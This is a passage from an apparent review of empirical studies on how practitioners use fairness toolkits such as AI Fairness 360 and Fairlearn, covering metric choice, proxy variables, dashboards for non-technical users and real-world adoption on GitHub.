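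Richardson and colleagues call toolkits "incredibly impactful" on users' decisions. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) quotes a difference in people's willingness to deploy a model before and after a fairness analysis, which appears to be their evidence. Richardson and colleagues also concluded that toolkits need to present results much better, which supports the complaint in Lee and Singh's study that results are hard to explain.

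A changed decision is not necessarily a better one, since an unsuitable metric can lead someone to reject a good model. Participants also did not have to choose a metric or run any code, so the study could not reveal mistakes at those steps.

### A model for allocating tutoring

Deng and colleagues left those steps to the participants in their 2022 study, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. Lee and Singh co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier findings. Counts of what people did are less easily biased towards an expected answer than summaries of opinions, but Lee and Singh had already published a list of gaps when they helped to interpret these sessions.

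Eleven practitioners who were new to fairness toolkits first built a model to allocate tutoring to students, then tried AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn while thinking aloud. The researchers also ran an anonymous survey to see how far the results applied to other people, and 56 others completed at least one section.

Most of the eleven participants copied example code, and only one reasoned about the implications of the metric or feature they had chosen. Programmers learn most software libraries by copying examples, which usually does little harm because a bad fit soon causes an error. Fairness code, however, runs without errors even with the wrong metric. If a participant copied code that equalises loan approval rates into the tutoring task, the model would offer tutoring to equal shares of boys and girls, even if one group needed it more. Some participants may have considered this without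 saying so, since a think-aloud study records only what people say. But the result supports the 2021 finding that toolkits give too little guidance on metrics. It also suggests that understanding a toolkit's output is harder than getting it to run.

Seven participants had framed the task as regression, which predicts a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts students into categories such as pass and fail, because the toolkits supported it better. Suppose a school has few tutors and the pass mark is 10 out of 20. A model that predicts grades lets the school put a student heading for a 3 ahead of one heading for a 9. A classifier predicts that both will fail. A predicted probability of failing would restore some of the order, but the school would no longer know how far behind each student was.

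Lee and Singh had listed limited adaptability as a gap in the toolkits. These five participants worked around it by changing the problem to fit the toolkit, and people who do that may never think to complain about the gap.

Ten of the eleven participants said they would adopt a toolkit only if it was easy to integrate into their existing work. This matches another of the 2021 gaps, but the evidence is again self-reported. The session used a supplied task, so it could not show how difficult integration would be on a company's own systems.

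### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Nine participants treated sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to fix bias by removing or ignoring sensitive features. This can leave much of the bias in place, because other columns may be proxies that carry some of the same information.

Suppose a school trains a tutoring model on teachers' past referrals. Boys and girls needed help equally often, but the teachers referred 40 of 100 boys and only 20 of 100 girls. Eighty of the boys and 20 of the girls took woodwork. Within each sex, teachers were no more likely to refer woodwork students than others.

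With sex in the data, the model gives each boy a score of 0.40 and each girl 0.20. If the school offers tutoring to the 100 students with the highest scores, every place goes to a boy. Without the sex column, the model gives woodwork students the higher score, because 36 of the 100 who take woodwork had a referral (32 boys and 4 girls), compared with 24 of the 100 who don't. The places then go to the woodwork students, who are 80 boys and 20 girls. Deleting the column helps, but boys still get four times as many places as girls for the same need.

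A more recent experiment gives a more favourable picture of removal. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, gave non-experts ten minutes to build the best-performing loan model they could from US mortgage records. Half saw only performance figures. The others also got a warning when they selected race, gender or ethnicity as a feature and, after training, a chart of the model's true positive rate for each group.

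| Average per model | Performance figures only | With warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features used, out of three | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.142 | 0.047 |

People who saw the warning and chart used fewer sensitive features, and the gap in their models was about a third as large as in other participants' models. The experiment cannot separate the warning's effect from the chart's, because the chart may have led people to improve their models in other ways. It was also small. Li and Toxtli-Hernández recruited 48 people, excluded 14 and analysed the other 34.

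The outcome measure is also weak because the records contain lenders' decisions, so a "true positive" is an applicant whom a lender approved and the model would also approve. If lenders had wrongly refused good applicants from one group, the gap would not reflect it. As in the woodwork example, deletion reduced the disparity without removing it. Deletion helps less when the remaining columns still reveal what was deleted.

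A warning that covers only the named attributes misses proxies. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues describe a tool that tries to cover proxies too. It runs inside JupyterLab, where many data scientists write code, and notifies them as they work about sensitive attributes, proxies, missing data and differences in performance between groups. The researchers built it because existing fairness tools focus on finished models and neglect earlier decisions, a gap that Lee and Singh also identified.

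Programmers can now also get example code from a language model, and that code may have the opposite fault of including sensitive attributes. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) tested nine models and found that on average they included these attributes in 88.3 percent of the machine learning pipelines they generated. The figure ranged from 71.2 percent for Gemma 3 27B to 98.6 percent for CodeGemma 7B, both small open models that are far behind today's best. The paper treats leaving the attributes out as the most basic fairness principle. But a practitioner who deleted them from the code, as Deng and colleagues' participants did, could still end up with a biased model.

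### Hospital data, with and without a toolkit

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, asked what difference a toolkit makes. They gave 30 practitioners a healthcare dataset and a brief from a hospital that wanted to cut costs by predicting which patients would return within 30 days. Twenty participants already knew Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 and could use it for the task. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness methods, did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one of the two, and then used it on a similar task about predicting the use of medical services. This design let the researchers compare the same ten people before and after the tutorial, and compare participants with different backgrounds.

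The toolkits helped the newcomers. Before the tutorial, thinking about fairness did not come naturally to them. Afterwards, they discussed how their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed metrics against each other and against accuracy, and began to consider remedies. Experienced participants used toolkits to work faster and to explain the issue to colleagues who could not code.

Nobody did the second task without the tutorial, so some of this improvement may have come from practice or the interviewers' questions. One participant said the discussion as a whole had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

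The toolkits also encouraged some participants to stop thinking too early. Twelve of the 30 took them at face value, for example by running every available metric without considering what it meant, or by accepting a model once an arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value. The twelve were six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine participants with some experience and two of the eleven with the most. This is direct evidence of the false confidence Lee and Singh had warned about. One participant said that "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it", but a toolkit can correctly calculate equal opportunity for a problem where equal opportunity is the wrong goal.

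Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that toolkits changed how much people thought about harms that no fairness metric measures, such as offensive categories in the data, the energy used in training, or a model that should not exist. More than half of the experienced participants worried that toolkits narrow people's thinking, but the narrowing the researchers observed was a tendency to reduce unfair outcomes to a few numbers. This partly supports the argument in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* that toolkits present ethics as technical work.

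How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. All ten participants who had learned more through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged the metrics by the use case. Formal teaching did not always help. Four participants had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits but raised no harms during the interview. Some people without fairness training did well because they had long experience with machine learning. Three of them checked the model's performance on subgroups of patients without knowing that equalised odds existed.

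Personal background also played a part. One participant, trained in industrial design, wanted to map how the hospital would use the model before building it. Another, who belonged to several disadvantaged groups, felt an obligation to work on fairness. These are patterns among a few people, and they overlap. For instance, someone who cares about fairness is more likely to seek out researchers who study it, so contact with those researchers may not be what made them critical.

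The study also qualifies two of the 2021 gaps. Having some functions in only one toolkit did not seem to be a major obstacle, because participants used other methods when they needed to. But both tasks had two possible outcomes, the kind of problem toolkits handle best, so nobody had the difficulty that led Deng and colleagues' participants to abandon regression. On integration, some participants said they chose AI Fairness 360 because it was compatible with their other software, and others gave the same reason for choosing Fairlearn. They often did not know both toolkits, so their answers are poor evidence about which is easier to integrate.

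### Colleagues who do not write code

Lee and Singh's participants wanted results that non-technical colleagues could understand. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard designed for non-technical users. It presents four metrics for a system that recommends job vacancies, combines them into one fairness score, and lets users click through to the details. The researchers tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, using invented data in which they had planted biases.

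After a tutorial, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. Fourteen gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when the answer was "female", and 14 were wrong. Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but those who did better on a comprehension test on the metrics and the score were not. The median result on that test was 40 percent before the tasks and 43 percent after them.

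Participants also could not judge their own understanding well. Their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics, but only 0.26 with their test scores (1 would be a perfect match). A company will therefore learn little about whether its staff understand a dashboard by asking them. Even specialists can make mistakes. Verheyden and colleagues define the impact ratio so that low values suggest discrimination, but later in the paper they describe a high ratio as a sign of unfairness.

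Clearer presentation therefore closes only part of the gap Lee and Singh found in 2021. It let most people find the worst-off group, which the dashboard shows at a glance. Choosing between metrics or approving a model takes more understanding than most of them had after about 17 minutes with the tasks. At least 18 people also reported feeling overwhelmed, even though the designers had tried to limit the information on each page.

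### Outside the session

In all these studies, the researchers supplied the problem and the data, and no real student, patient or applicant depended on the result. Participants also tended to be willing. Balayn and colleagues' participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited through the toolkits' own chat channels, who typically wanted to learn about algorithmic harms or help research. In an ordinary company, more people may skip the fairness check altogether. But practitioners at work have weeks to recover from a poor first choice and may have a colleague who spots it, so judging them by their first attempts could also underestimate them.

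A session of an hour or two also leaves out the organisation a practitioner works in. Only five of 31 respondents in Deng and colleagues' survey reported a defined fairness process at work. Without one, Balayn and colleagues' participants said, there may be no time set aside for the work, no requirements that mention harm, and no agreement on who is responsible. Many said that they could point out a harm but that whoever had requested the model decided whether to deploy it. One thought a company would struggle to admit publicly to post-processing, because changing a model's outputs to make them fairer could look like adding bias. Interviewees can describe such pressures, but a short task can't show how often these pressures override a toolkit's results.

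In *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (October 2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues found 1,096 GitHub projects that appeared to use a fairness toolkit. Almost half were academic material or code for reproducing research papers, and only 20 distinct projects remained after the researchers selected practical applications. The code in these 20 projects called a toolkit 106 times, 99 times to measure or display bias and seven times to reduce it.

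The imbalance fits Lee and Singh's finding that toolkits give too little help with mitigation, but the sample does not represent companies well. Ten of the 20 projects started and ended between September and December 2024, and two of those have the same course number in their names, so some are probably student coursework. The search also missed functions that programmers had renamed on import and could not detect remedies outside the toolkits, such as collecting more data or retraining the people who label it. The seven calls therefore do not show how many projects tried to fix the bias they had measured.
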